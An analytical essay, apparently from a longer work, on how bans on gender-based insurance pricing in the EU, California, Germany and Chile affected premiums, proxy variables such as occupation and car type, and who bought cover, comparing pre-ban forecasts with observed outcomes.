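The method also requires the insurer or a regulator to collect the banned information, because separating the effect of engine size from that of sex requires knowing the sex of the drivers in the data. The EU rules still let insurers record sex, but data on ethnicity are often incomplete, and customers may not want to provide them. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025) addresses the case in which the sensitive data are available only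 in a privacy-protected form. Sometimes the calculation is impossible even with full data. If a customer attended a girls' college, for example, there is no comparable man to include in the average.

Competition could also undermine Oxera's neutral prices. At these prices, the insurer makes £100 on each 1-litre car, loses £200 on each 3-litre car, and collects £10,000 less than the £385,000 it needs. Raising every price by 2.7% would cover the shortfall, and Lindholm and colleagues suggest other corrections. But a rival could still omit sex from its pricing, charge drivers of small cars £1,150 and leave the large cars to other insurers. Oxera therefore called the neutral prices unsustainable unless money moves between the two groups, much as risk equalisation moves it between health insurers.

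### Forecasts from insurers' own data

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, compared the two methods using a German car insurer's contracts for 2011, the year before the EU ban took effect. They used compulsory liability policies with a single driver, about 24,600 held by men and 13,100 by women. Because accidents were too rare to reveal the insurer's pricing formula, the researchers estimated it from the premiums. They then calculated what each customer would pay if the insurer dropped sex from the formula or averaged out its effect.

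At ages 21 to 25, women paid €129 a year less than men who were otherwise identical. From 26 to 65 the sexes paid about the same, and at 71 to 75 women paid €37 more. The two unisex methods gave nearly identical premiums in the middle age groups but differed for young and old drivers. The difference was largest for young women, who would pay noticeably less if the insurer simply dropped sex than under the other method. Young women drove less powerful cars, averaging 59 kilowatts against 78 for young men, so the insurer could still partly infer their sex from their cars.

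Aseervatham and colleagues attribute the weak proxy effects in middle age to low correlations between sex and the other variables. The correlations were low, but middle-aged men and women also already paid similar premiums, so proxies had little to restore. Dropping sex barely reduced the share of premium variation that the model explained (from 83.9% to 83.6%), but this too could just mean that sex mattered little for most customers.

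They also simulated data in which a correlation of 0.6 restored about 30% of the difference between the groups, close to the 36% predicted by squaring the correlation. They warned that an insurer could strengthen the proxies without new information, for example by letting the effect of engine power vary with age.

All these results are forecasts that assume the mix of customers and the insurer's variables stay the same. More recent work of this kind also finds small effects. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, studied a motor portfolio in which women's expected damage claims were about a third lower than those of comparable men. Even so, dropping sex from the model gave almost the same prices as averaging it out, because the permitted variables were poor predictors of sex. In a second dataset, of 172,559 European policyholders, they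 changed one characteristic of a customer at a time and split the resulting price change into a direct effect and a proxy effect. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%.

Sex may be unusually hard to infer from the facts that car insurers collect, so weak proxies for sex in motor insurance are no reason to expect weak proxies for race elsewhere. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) examined algorithms that predict which defendants in New York City should be detained before trial. The commonly used algorithms exclude race, but nearly all their inputs are correlated with it. Yang and Dobbie found substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged black defendants, and removing those effects substantially reduced the number of black defendants the algorithms would detain.

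### Occupation in Britain

According to Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, a premium index from the AA, a British motoring organisation, suggested that insurers gave more weight to occupation and other variables once they could no longer use sex. Some occupations are mostly male and others mostly female, so a driver's job could serve as a proxy for sex.

The credit-rating agency Fitch Ratings argued instead that insurers were interested in occupation because a person's job is a valid sign of driving habits and lifestyle. A 2011 survey by the price comparison site Confused.com had found lower quotes for harbour-ship pilots, who are mostly men, than for nurses, who are mostly women. The highest quotes went to owners of mobile discos, who drive late at night, when fatal accidents are most common.

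This is good evidence that occupation predicts risk in its own right, but poor evidence about what happened after the ban, because in 2011 insurers could still ask for a driver's sex and had no need of a proxy. Occupation can have its own effect, β, and also gain the extra weight γδ once sex is removed. Comparing quotes for different occupations before and after the ban would help to separate the two. If quotes for male-dominated jobs rose relative to quotes for female-dominated ones when the ban took effect, mainly among young drivers, that would suggest a proxy effect. It would not prove one, because insurers might have been refining their use of occupation anyway, or claims might have changed more in some jobs than in others.

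The law is hard to apply to variables that both predict risk in their own right and act as proxies for sex. Grennan (2012) asked Irish actuaries whether nursing justified a lower premium or was a proxy for gender. The law firm Pinsent Masons advised that using shoe size as a direct proxy would be unlawful, and that higher premiums for builders could amount to indirect discrimination even if builders did crash more often. The European Commission's test would allow the builders' premium, because it asks whether a variable is a risk factor in its own right. But Oxera pointed out that a variable with a tiny effect of its own and a strong correlation with sex could pass that test and still mostly reflect the difference in risk between the sexes.

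People also disagree about what counts as proxy discrimination. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that some definitions depend on statistical association, others on causal effects or intentions. An insurer that refits its model without sex has a proxy effect in the statistical sense, whether or not anyone intended it.

### California's ban

From 1 January 2019, California barred car insurers from using gender to set prices. According to *Gendered Market Devices* (2024), regulators wanted insurance practice to fit a new state law that let residents identify as non-binary. Many people expected young men to pay less and young women to pay more, and United Policyholders' *Gender can no longer be used to calculate auto insurance rates* put the possible difference at up to $500.

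In a preliminary draft, *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination*, Demirci (2022) compared households' spending on car insurance before and after the ban, using national survey data from 2010 to 2020. Before the ban, men under 25 paid about 15% more than women of the same age.

Demirci used two comparisons to estimate how much the ban narrowed this gap. The gap shrank by about 6 percentage points (standard error 2.6) relative to the gap between older men and women in California, and by about 4 points (standard error 1.8) relative to the gap among under-25s in states that still allowed pricing by gender. (The draft's introduction also has a figure of 8 points for the first comparison, but the detailed results and the abstract both support 6.) More than half of the original gap remained under either estimate.

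Both comparisons have weaknesses. The ban also covered older drivers, and Stateline's *California Now Prohibits Use of Gender in Determining Auto Insurance Rates* (2019) reported studies in which women over 25 often paid more than men. If the ban lowered those women's premiums, the comparison with older drivers would overstate the change among the young, although Demirci's data show almost no gap at older ages. The comparison with other states depends heavily on adjustments for drivers' characteristics and cars. Without them, the estimate is 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because this comparison has only one treated state, the true uncertainty is also larger than the standard error implies. Both comparisons use household spending, which reflects how much cover people chose as well as its price.

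The remaining gap could come from proxies or from real differences in what young men drive and how far. To separate these, Demirci used the pricing formulas that insurers must disclose to state regulators and a travel survey that showed which cars were most typical of young men, including several pickups. Before the ban, insurers rated these cars about 7% riskier than gender-neutral cars, which young men were no more likely to drive than anyone else. After the ban, the difference was about 14%. In the spending data, premiums for Californians with pickups rose by about 9% relative to other drivers, while premiums for owners of gender-neutral cars showed no clear change.

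This is more direct evidence than a simulation can give, because the formulas actually changed. But the rival reading still applies, because the pickup estimate compares Californians with one another and would look the same if pickups had become more expensive to repair or had started to cause more damage everywhere. The same comparison in states without a ban would help settle this. If insurers there raised their scores for pickups by as much, the ban was probably not the cause.

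### What proxies do to the cost of a ban

The market from the previous section shows how proxies change the cost. Low-risk people have expected claims of £600 and high-risk people £1,000. For each £100 added to their price, 5% of the low-risk group leave. Without a proxy, the common price is £811. Suppose that 80% of high-risk people and 20% of low-risk people drive red cars, the rest drive blue ones, and colour has no effect on claims. If insurers set a separate price for each colour, red cars cost about £931 to insure and blue cars about £683.

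The efficiency loss per low-risk person falls from £11 to about £7, because prices are closer to most people's risk and fewer of the low-risk group leave. The transfer to the high-risk group falls from £189 to about £119 per person. The proxy therefore removes a little over a third of both the harm and the intended benefit.

The proxy also redistributes money within each group. Low-risk people with red cars pay £120 more than they would if insurers had no proxy, only because they resemble the high-risk group. High-risk people with blue cars get the largest discount. In California, a careful woman with a pickup may have lost money both when insurers stopped using her sex and when they raised the score for her truck. Employers who lose access to credit or criminal records can similarly burden applicants by relying on other signals.

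Proxies can cause losses of their own. In Oxera's example, a woman who replaces her 3-litre car with a 1-litre one cuts her expected claims by £1,000 but her premium by £1,550, so she may give up the larger car even if it was worth its true cost to her. Insurers may also spend money to rebuild information they used to get by asking one question. Oxera expected some to try psychometric tests, tracking devices in cars or advertising aimed at the lower-risk sex. Such advertising only changes which insurer gets which customers. A tracking device might predict risk better than sex did if it measures mileage and speed, for which sex was a rough substitute, but customers would lose some privacy.

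## What was forecast for prices before the EU gender ban, and what happened?

Prices should change less after a ban if insurers can use drivers' cars and jobs as partial proxies for sex. The best-known British forecast, which made little allowance for this, was that young women's car insurance prices would rise by up to 25%.

### Four forecasts

The earliest of the main forecasts concerned annuities. In 2004, the Equal Opportunities Commission, a public body that promoted sex equality in Britain, published the Pensions Policy Institute's *An analysis of unisex annuity rates*. Chris Curry and Alison O'Connell expected the best unisex rate to settle about three-quarters of the way up from the women's rate to the men's. Among people who shopped around, women would then get 10% more income and men 3% less. But 80% of people had pension funds below £30,000, which most annuity providers would not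 accept from another firm. These people would have to take their own provider's rate, which could cut men's income by up to 13% and give women no gain. Curry and O'Connell concluded that about three-quarters of pensioners with annuities would lose income, including some widows who depended on a husband's annuity.

The Association of British Insurers (ABI) commissioned Oxera's *The use of gender in insurance pricing* (2010). For car insurance, the actuarial consultancy EMB took the models that several large insurers used to predict claims, removed sex from each one and recalculated the expected claims on every policy. Average expected claims rose by almost 25% for women under 25 and fell by about 10% for men of the same age. For some young women, the increase was more than 50%.

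EMB fitted the new models to the old models' predictions rather than to actual claims, which limited how far the remaining variables could act as proxies for sex. One large insurer allowed proxies when it modelled its own data, and forecast a price rise of only 15% for a 17-year-old woman and an equal fall for a 17-year-old man. The two forecasts cover different customers, so proxies may explain only part of the difference.

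Oxera also cited results from American bans. Montana stopped insurers from pricing by sex or marital status in 1985, and an industry body then surveyed 12 insurers. Premiums had risen by 18% to 20% for single women aged 23 and fallen by 27% to 28% for single men of that age. Married women aged 23 paid 56% to 59% more, but the law had removed both rating factors, so the ban on pricing by sex may not explain the whole rise.

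The German insurers' association paid for Oxera's 2011 study, which used data from seven EU countries, including quotes from price comparison websites. HM Treasury took its 2012 motor forecast largely from the ABI paper and used worked examples for other products. The table uses those examples, which do not match the Treasury's summary page. That page gave a rise of 10% to 15% for women's life cover and a 13% fall in men's annuities.

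| Forecast | Funder | Car insurance | Life insurance | Annuity income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions Policy Institute, 2004 | Equal Opportunities Commission | – | – | Women +10%, men −3% (best rates) |
| Oxera, 2010 | ABI | Under 25: women up to +25%, men up to −10% | – | Most annuitants −2% or more |
| Oxera, 2011 | German insurers' association | Women aged 20: +11% or more | Women aged 40: +30% or more | Men aged 65: −5% or more |
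| HM Treasury, 2012 | UK government | 17 to 25: women +24%, men −9% | Women +21%, men −7% | Women +5%, men −1% |

### Would the average price rise?

Several of these figures include "or more" because Oxera expected unisex prices to end up above the weighted average of the old men's and women's prices. An insurer setting a unisex price does not know how many men and women it will attract, so it may add a margin in case it gets more of the expensive group. For evidence, Oxera looked at the Netherlands and Belgium, which had required unisex car insurance since 2008.

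Taxes, car values and road conditions differ between countries, so Oxera compared the premiums of 20-year-olds with those of 40-year-olds in the same country. In the Netherlands, 20-year-olds of either sex paid about 80% more. In Germany and France, which still allowed pricing by sex, young men paid 60% to 70% more than 40-year-old men, and young women paid 35% to 40% more than 40-year-old women. If the Dutch figure were a simple average of those for men and women, it would have been about 50%.

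The Dutch figure is higher than the 60% to 70% that insurers would have reached by treating every 20-year-old as a man, so something besides the ban may have raised prices for young Dutch drivers. Dutch prices from before 2008 would have helped to settle this, but Oxera reported in 2010 that it could find no data to track premiums in the EU countries that already had a ban.

### Annuities and life insurance after the ban

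The financial data firm Moneyfacts compared annuity rates from shortly before and after 21 December 2012. According to Key Advice's *Female annuity rates up after EU Gender Directive* (2013), a 65-year-old woman with £50,000 could get £2,617 a year after that date, up 3% from £2,542. A man of the same age also got £2,617, down 2.7% from £2,690.

The 10% gain that the Pensions Policy Institute had forecast for women was no longer possible even before the ban began. Its 2004 figures imply that the best rates for men were about 13% above those for women, but by late 2012 the average difference was less than 6%. Women would therefore have gained less than 6% on average, even if every insurer had raised their rates to match men's.

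The new rate was almost exactly halfway between the old ones, although men bought most annuities. Insurers told HM Treasury that men held 66% to 78% of policies at firms that sold no joint policies. Weighted by those shares, the old rates average between £2,640 and £2,657, so the unisex rate was about 1% to 1.5% below that average. This gap fits Oxera's argument that insurers would price cautiously. It could also reflect a small general fall in annuity rates over those weeks, or Moneyfacts' method of averaging across providers without weighting them by sales.

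Much less evidence has been published on life insurance. The forecast price changes were large and differed by country. Oxera expected women's premiums to rise more in Spain, Poland and the Czech Republic, where middle-aged men's death rates exceed women's by more than in Germany or the Netherlands. Testing these forecasts would require quotes from just before and just after the ban, for people of the same age and health and for the same sum and term. Joint policies for a man and a woman would need to be analysed separately, because the Treasury expected the ban to leave their prices largely unchanged.

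### Car insurance quotes

Figures for British car insurance differ. Uswitch's *One month on from EU gender ruling and young women pay the price* (2013) reported that prices rose 50% for women aged 17 and 18 and 8% for women overall, and fell 6% for men. The British Insurance Brokers' Association estimated a 14% rise for women and an 8% fall for men, but loveMONEY's *Car insurance quotes fall for women as providers lose money* (2013) reported that by January insurers were cutting women's prices again to win back customers.

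The AA's index rose only 4.7% for women aged 17 to 22 in the last quarter of 2012, according to Insurance Times' *AA research shows continued pricing slump*, but the ban covered only the last 11 days of that quarter. Simon Douglas, an AA director, said of the overall figure that "never has an average been so meaningless". In the first quarter of 2013, Confused.com's index rose 13.6% for women aged 17 to 20 and fell 3.8% for men of the same age, according to Actuarial Post's *Young female drivers hardest hit by EU gender directive*.

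All these figures record quotes at particular times, with no estimate of what prices would have been without the ban. They also start too late to capture changes insurers made in advance, and insurers had almost two years' notice. Already in the first quarter of 2012, the AA's index for women aged 17 to 22 rose by 4.8% while the overall index fell by 1.1%. Insurance Times' *AA figures reveal 4.8% increase for 17 to 22-year-old drivers* attributed this to insurers preparing for the ruling.

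Confused.com's figures suggest that the early changes were large. Men aged 17 to 20 paid about £1,760 more than women of that age in the first quarter of 2012, about £975 more in the last quarter of that year, and £592 more in the first quarter of 2013. The first two gaps are inferred from percentage changes published with the third. About two-thirds of the narrowing came before the ban's first full quarter. Some of the narrowing may have had other causes, since premiums for young men were already falling.

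Prices were also falling across the whole market. Over the year to the first quarter of 2013, the average quote fell by 9.8% in Confused.com's index and by 4.1% in the AA's, according to Insurance Times' *Average motor premium was £746 in Q1 2013*. By the end of 2013, every age group was getting lower quotes than a year before. Averaging men's and women's prices cannot by itself make both cheaper, although Honest John's *Average cost of car insurance falls 12.5%* (2014) suggested that equalisation looked like "good news for the majority of drivers".

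A more likely cause is an April 2013 change in the law on personal injury claims, which aimed to reduce legal costs and fraud. It could have affected prices before April, because a one-year policy sold in January covers accidents until the following January.

### The same drivers a year apart

Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen (2014), in *Surprising Selection Effects in the UK Car Insurance Market*, mainly studied the puzzle of why basic third-party insurance cost more than comprehensive cover, but their data are also useful for studying the ban. They requested quotes through a comparison website in June 2012 and June 2013 for drivers aged 23 and 44 in three occupations, keeping 15 other details the same, including the car and the mileage.

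The average quote for comprehensive cover at age 23 in 2012 was £1,533 for men and £1,142 for women. In 2013 the unisex average was £1,122, slightly below the women's average the year before. Cannon and colleagues noted that the injury-claims reform might explain the lower prices.

The quotes for 44-year-olds give a rough idea of how far prices fell across the market, because men and women of that age had paid almost the same (£453 and £425). The unisex quote in 2013 was £375, about 15% below the average of those two. If prices for 23-year-olds would have fallen by the same proportion without the ban, a young woman would have paid about £975 and a young man about £1,310. The actual price of £1,122 was 15% above that estimate for women and 14% below it for men. The same calculation gives a rise for women of 11% using only the cheapest tenth of quotes, and 14% for third-party cover.

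This is a crude difference-in-differences with two ages and two dates, and it goes wrong if the injury reform cut the cost of insuring young and older drivers by different amounts. But it avoids two problems with the indices, because the drivers stay the same and the calculation allows for the falling market. It also shows no sign of the extra margin that Oxera expected, since the unisex price at 23 was about 2% below the simple average of the two counterfactual prices.

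Insurers may also have changed the terms of cover. In 2012, among the cheapest quarter of quotes for 23-year-old solicitors, each £1 off the premium came with £1.34 to £1.73 of extra excess, the part of a claim that customers pay themselves. In 2013, it came with £4.36. Cannon and colleagues note that the Rothschild–Stiglitz model predicts a change in this direction, because insurers that cannot ask about risk directly rely more on customers' choice of policy to reveal it. Drivers who wanted a cheaper policy with a higher excess got a worse deal, which an index of average premiums would not show.

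### Did the ban widen the gap between men and women?

A few years later, several outlets reported that men's premiums had risen further above women's despite the ban. Insurance Business' *Controversy as premiums surge and gender gap widens* put the gap at £101 at the end of 2016. loveMONEY's *EU Gender Directive* (2017) reported figures from Comparethemarket in which it grew from 20% to 27%. The blog backofmind argued that insurers had previously given women too little credit for safe driving. Once insurers could not use sex, it argued, they put more weight on mileage, claims and convictions, and found that women were cheaper to insure than they had thought.

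Comparethemarket's 20% figure dates from January 2013, when the ban was already in force, so its data show only what happened under unisex pricing. Combining that figure with an earlier one from another website would be unreliable because the websites' estimates differ. In early 2013, Uswitch put the gap at 2% and Confused.com put it at about 4%.

Confused.com's index covers both periods. The table combines figures from Insurance Times' *And the gender gap gets narrower despite premium increases for males*, youTalk-insurance's *Research shows women are really ‘better’ drivers than men*, Confused.com's *Has car insurance gone up?* (2026) and the reports already mentioned.

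| Date | Men | Women | Gap | Gap as a share of women's premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2012 | £807 | £695 | £112 | 16% |
| First quarter of 2013 | – | – | £27 | about 4% |
| Fourth quarter of 2013 | £671 | £610 | £61 | 10% |
| Fourth quarter of 2016 | £812 | £711 | £101 | 14% |
| Second quarter of 2018 | £793 | £701 | £92 | 13% |
| September 2026 | £764 | £628 | £136 | 22% |

The gap shrank sharply when the ban took effect and then grew back. Karl Murphy of the consultancy Towers Watson said at the end of 2013 that men were no longer benefiting from the corrections insurers had made immediately after the ban. In July 2017 the gap reached £120, close to the £121 of December 2011. It is now larger than before the ban, but other things have also changed in the 14 years between the two figures.

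The gap between men's and women's average premiums can widen like this even when identical drivers pay identical prices. Suppose a small car costs £500 to insure and a large one £900, regardless of the driver's sex. If 60% of men and 40% of women drive large cars, men pay £740 on average and women £660, a gap of £80. If dearer repairs then raise the premium for large cars to £1,100, the averages become £860 and £740, and the gap grows to £120, although no insurer has used sex to set prices. The gap equals the difference in the shares driving large cars (20 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in price between the cars, so it grows when either of them does.

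Men and women differ in ways that matter to insurers. In 2018, according to youTalk-insurance, men's cars were worth £8,654 on average and women's £7,090, and men's average claim was slightly larger. Some of the remaining gap may come from proxies, but we can't tell how much from the averages. The index averages the five best quotes for each person who asks for one that quarter, so the gap can change because different people use the site.

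The blog may still be right that insurers looked harder for other signs of risk because they had lost an easy one. But a rise in the average gap is weak evidence for this, since more expensive repairs or a growing difference in the cars people drive would have the same effect. A reader of backofmind also objected that equal averages were never the aim. A man with a small car, low mileage and a clean record can now get the same price as a woman with the same details, which he could not before the ban.

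### Which forecasts held

The forecasts were right about the direction of price changes for annuities and young drivers, but the direction was easy to predict, because any unisex price between the two old prices is higher for the sex that had paid less and lower for the other.

The ABI best forecast the size of the change in annuities. It predicted "2% or more", and the observed fall for men was 2.7%. The Pensions Policy Institute's forecast of 3% for men was also close, but its forecast of 10% for women was more than three times the observed rise. The Treasury's example was too favourable to both sexes. Oxera's forecast of 5% for men was too high for Britain, although it summarised samples from several countries.

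The ABI's forecast of a 25% rise in young women's car insurance premiums is plausible as an average. It is higher than the 11% to 15% estimated for 23-year-olds, but it covered all women under 25, and the youngest stood to face the largest increases. Women aged 17 to 20 paid 20.7% more in early 2013 than a year earlier, while the average quote fell by 9.8%, so their premiums rose by about a third relative to the market. Oxera's forecast of "11% or more" for women aged 20 also holds, but only because it set a minimum.

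Annuity prices slightly support the prediction that unisex prices would exceed the old average, but the fixed motor quotes do not. The Treasury's forecast of a £300 million net cost to motorists is harder to test, because that requires estimating what the whole market would have charged without the ban. In its impact assessment, the Treasury planned no review of the policy. In 2014, an official answer published by Ireland's parliament called the exact movement in premiums "difficult to determine" and added that the European Commission intended to monitor prices. The life insurance forecasts, which included the largest percentage increases, remain untested.

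## Did gender bans change who bought insurance, and how much?

A unisex price becomes inefficient only when it changes what people buy. Under the selection model above, women should buy more of the cover that became cheaper for them, and men should drop some of the cover that became more expensive for them. Two German studies looked for these responses after the EU ban. Chile adopted a similar ban for health insurance in 2020, and official figures there show how accurate a detailed forecast was.

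### Germany's two health systems

Most Germans have public health insurance. Its premiums depend only on income, it accepts everyone, and it covers relatives without an income for free. About 10% of the population has private insurance instead. Private insurers base premiums on each applicant's health risk and can reject applicants. Only certain groups may buy private insurance: civil servants, the self-employed, employees who earn more than a threshold (€57,600 a year in 2017) and "mini-jobbers", who earn €450 a month or less. Returning to public insurance is difficult, and the law bars people over 55 from doing so.

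Before December 2012, private insurers could charge women more than men, because women use more health care on average. The ban did not change public premiums, which had never depended on sex, so it made private insurance more attractive to women and less attractive to men.

Huang and Salm (2018), in *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection*, studied who moved between the two systems. They used 2004 to 2015 data on people aged 26 to 54 from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a representative survey that interviews the same people every year. Because the ban affected both sexes, they estimated how much the gap between men's and women's switching rates changed, after adjusting for income, job, family, health and attitude to risk. This method cannot show whether more women went private or fewer men did.

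The survey recorded only 820 switches from public to private insurance in almost 97,000 yearly observations. Before the court's ruling, women were 0.6 percentage points less likely than comparable men to switch in a given year. In 2013 and 2014 the gap was 0.4 points smaller (standard error 0.1), a reduction of about two-thirds. These figures are small partly because most people in the sample were not entitled to leave the public system. Among those who clearly were, the gap was 2.0 points before the ruling and narrowed by 1.2 points (standard error 0.4).

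| Group | Women's switching rate minus men's, before the ban | Change after the ban (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | −0.4 points | +0.3 (0.1) |
| Self-employed | −2.9 points | +3.7 (1.1) |
| Mini-jobbers | −1.6 points | +2.0 (0.7) |
| Civil servants | −4.7 points | −11.2 (9.6) |

The response was largest among the self-employed, who pay the whole premium themselves. Civil servants get a subsidy for private insurance but not for public insurance, so Huang and Salm expected price to matter less to them. The estimate for civil servants is too imprecise to confirm this because it is based on only 630 observations.

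One result weakens the case that the ban caused the change. In 2010, before the court ruled, the gap was already 0.5 points smaller than in earlier years (standard error 0.3), and it then returned to its old size for two years. The 2010 figure is imprecise and could be chance, and the later change lasted for both years that Huang and Salm could observe. But the 0.4-point effect is no larger than a change that occurred without any ban.

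They found no clear change in moves from private to public insurance, which the law mostly prevents. The overall mix of customers changed slowly because few people switch each year. Before 2010, women were 5.3 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have private insurance. In 2013 and 2014, the gap was still 4.6 points.

### Whose cost is a worse risk pool?

In 2012, German private insurers' outpatient claims were more than 50% higher per woman than per man. If women make up a larger share of the people who choose private insurance, the private risk pool becomes more expensive and the public one keeps more of the cheaper customers. Huang and Salm present this as a benefit, because critics had long accused private insurers of selecting the lowest-risk customers. *Private health insurance in Germany and Chile* describes the same concern in both countries, that the market tends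 to split by risk when people can choose between public and private insurance.

Suppose a man and a woman have the same income and would each pay €4,000 a year into the public system. Her treatment costs €3,000 and his costs €2,000. The public system has €1,000 left over if only he goes private, and €2,000 if only she does. The private insurer charges both the same price, so it is €1,000 worse off with her than with him. Total treatment costs are €5,000 either way.

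The €1,000 is a cost to the private insurer and an equal saving to the public system, so an analyst with only one set of accounts would miss that it is a transfer for society as a whole. Society loses if private premiums then rise enough to drive out people who valued private cover above its cost. Total spending could also rise, because German doctors receive higher fees for private patients.

The public system gains in this example only because it keeps the man. If the woman left and the man would have stayed anyway, the system would lose the €1,000 she contributes beyond her treatment costs. Huang and Salm's estimate is consistent with more women leaving, fewer men leaving or both, so it does not show whether the ban helped the public system's finances.

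They also looked for a shift in the use of health care and found no rise in private patients' doctor visits relative to public patients'. But visits are a crude measure of cost, and a few extra women per thousand would hardly change an average that includes all existing customers.

### Guarantees in German pensions

New customers can also respond to price through how much cover they choose when they sign a contract. Jaspersen, Richter and Soika (2015), in *On the Demand Effects of Rate Regulation*, tested this with 18,764 German annuity contracts that a large European insurer sold between 2011 and 2014. Customers pay in for years, often decades, and then receive an income for life. At the start they make two choices that affect how much insurance they get:

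- They pick a fund with 30%, 50% or 70% in shares. The insurer guarantees a minimum income however the fund performs, so a riskier fund makes the guarantee worth more, and the insurer charges more for it.
- They pick a guarantee period of up to about 30 years. If they die within it, their heirs receive the remaining payments.

Women live longer on average, so under the old prices they paid more for the income guarantee, and men paid more for the guarantee period. Unisex pricing should therefore lead women to choose riskier funds and shorter guarantee periods, and men to do the opposite.

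The control group was 12,840 Riester contracts, which are state-subsidised pensions that German law had required insurers to price without regard to sex since 2006. The ban did not affect these contracts, so their customers' choices could indicate what would have happened to the other 5,924 contracts without it.

| Choice | Predicted change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Men's share in risky assets | Lower | −3.4 points |
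| Women's share in risky assets | Higher | −3.1 points |
| Men's guarantee period | Longer | −0.8 years |
| Women's guarantee period | Shorter | −0.3 years |

The standard errors for men are 0.7 points and 0.3 years. Each of the women's figures is the sum of two of the study's estimates. Each sex now paid less for one of the guarantees, and the price model predicted that they would choose more of it. Instead, both sexes chose less of both guarantees, so only two of the four predictions had the right sign, and Jaspersen and colleagues rejected the model. Their evidence against it is stronger for the choice of fund than for the guarantee period, because the estimated fall in women's guarantee periods is small.

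These estimates rely heavily on the control group, Riester contracts. The average share in risky assets fell by 1.3 points in the contracts that the ban affected, from 44.1% to 42.9%, while it rose by 2.7 points in Riester contracts. The average guarantee period in the affected contracts rose slightly, from 15.4 to 15.6 years, but the estimated effect is a fall because the Riester average rose by 0.9 years. If Riester customers had their own reasons for changing their choices, much of the effect disappears. When Jaspersen and colleagues used only the newest version of the contracts, the estimates for men shrank to 1.9 points and 0.7 years, and both were only marginally significant.

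Jaspersen and colleagues suggest that bad publicity put customers off, though they call this "mere speculation" because they had no data on what customers had read or believed. The tabloid *Bild* wrote that "EVERYBODY" would now pay more, and consumer groups warned of price rises, so customers may have concluded that the guarantees had become poor value. Riester customers presumably saw the same newspapers, so the explanation works only if people understood that the warnings concerned other contracts. If it is right, the effect should also fade as the coverage does, which data on later contracts could show.

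The data also leave out everyone who decided not to buy. Among buyers of the affected contracts, the share who were women rose by about 35% for ordinary contracts and 41% for workplace pensions. Price theory predicts such a rise if better terms attracted women or worse terms put men off. Jaspersen and colleagues were reluctant to attribute the rise to the change in terms, because women's incomes were also rising and annuity sales depend heavily on the people who sell them. But because the data exclude non-buyers, their conclusion that the ban did not cause the shift in demand needed for adverse selection applies only to choices within a contract. People may ignore the price of an optional guarantee and still consider price when they decide whether to buy a pension at all.

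### Men who bought early

Some of the change in who bought annuities may have come from timing. *The surprising effect of the EU Gender directive on annuity sales* (Bolton, 2013) reported that men had made up about 70% of annuity customers at the insurer Aviva since 2007. From August 2012, more men began buying before the ban could lower their rates. They did this for long enough to depress sales until May or June 2013, because many men who would have retired by then had already done so. Bolton thought the publicity had led more people to buy early than the financial advantage justified. In the Moneyfacts figures, men's rates fell by only 2.7%.

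Suppose an insurer normally sells annuities to 70 men and 30 women a month. In the five months before a ban, 20 extra men a month buy early, and in the five months after it, 20 fewer men a month buy. Monthly sales to men then fall from 90 to 50, and men's share of customers falls from 75% to 62.5%. Comparing those two periods would suggest that the ban had cut men's purchases by 44%, although it changed only when some men bought. Comparing a year that ended before the rush with one that began after the slump would show no change.

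If German men hurried to sign contracts in the same way, part of the rise in women's share of annuity buyers was temporary. Timing could also have affected the results of the health insurance study, since men had a reason to switch to private insurance before the ban and women had a reason to wait. Both responses would have widened the gap between the sexes in 2011 and 2012, but it barely changed. The later narrowing was also as large in 2014 as in 2013, whereas it should have faded if it came from people changing when they switched.

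### The forecast for Chile

Chilean workers pay 7% of their wages to the public insurer, Fonasa, or buy a private plan that costs at least that much. Private insurers, known as Isapres, covered 13% of the population in 2024. Before the ban, women in their thirties paid about three times as much as men for the same private plan. After protests in 2019, the regulator required insurers to use a single price table for all plans sold from April 2020. Prices in the table don't vary by sex, and the table limits how much they can rise with age.

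Figueroa (2023), in *Adverse Selection and Equity in Insurance Markets with Guaranteed Renewable Contracts*, modelled people's plan choices between 2013 and 2016 and simulated the new table on those data, so the results are a forecast even though the paper appeared after the ban. In the simulation, women enter the private market because it is now cheaper for them. Their higher costs push up premiums, some young men leave for Fonasa, and premiums rise again until insurers regain their old profits.

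In the simulation, average premiums rose by 32%, falling 11% for women and rising 61% for men. Women under 45 went from 28% to 39% of the private market, and men under 45 went from 47% to 37%. Women gained the equivalent of $373 a year each, and men lost $279. The average loss across everyone was only $15 a year. The ban in this model is therefore almost entirely a transfer from men to women, and the 32% rise in premiums is a poor measure of its cost to consumers as a group.

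Several assumptions could make the simulated response too large or too quick. Figueroa assumed that all women and everyone over 55 would reconsider their plans, because the regulator had advertised the change to them. The results describe the market after it has settled, which could take many years. Insurers in the model also cannot change the plans they offer. *Gender-Based Pricing Ban in Health Insurance*, which modeled the ban later, also found that women gained and men lost. It found that ignoring changes in the plans understates men's losses.

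### What happened in Chile

The regulator publishes the number of men and women who hold private policies. The table combines the shares in Sánchez's *Análisis Estadístico del Sistema Isapre con Perspectiva de Género* (2025) with the totals in the Superintendencia de Salud's *Análisis de las Desafiliaciones en el Sistema Isapre* (2025). The totals include policyholders' dependants.

| December | Women's share of policyholders | People with private cover |
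|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 35.6% | 3.41 million |
| 2016 | 35.9% | 3.43 million |
| 2017 | 36.3% | 3.39 million |
| 2018 | 36.6% | 3.40 million |
| 2019 | 36.7% | 3.43 million |
| 2020 | 37.6% | 3.34 million |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 3.33 million |
| 2022 | 39.7% | 3.15 million |
| 2023 | 40.3% | 2.79 million |
| 2024 | 40.7% | 2.63 million |

Women's share of private policyholders rose by 4 points between 2019 and 2024, but it was already rising slowly before then. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have reached about 38.1% in 2024, 2.6 points below the actual figure. Women's share of the employed was 3.6 points higher than their share of policyholders in both 2015 and 2019, but only 0.5 points higher in 2024, which suggests an effect of about 3.1 points. Women's share of policyholders rose fastest in 2020 and 2021, just after the ban began.

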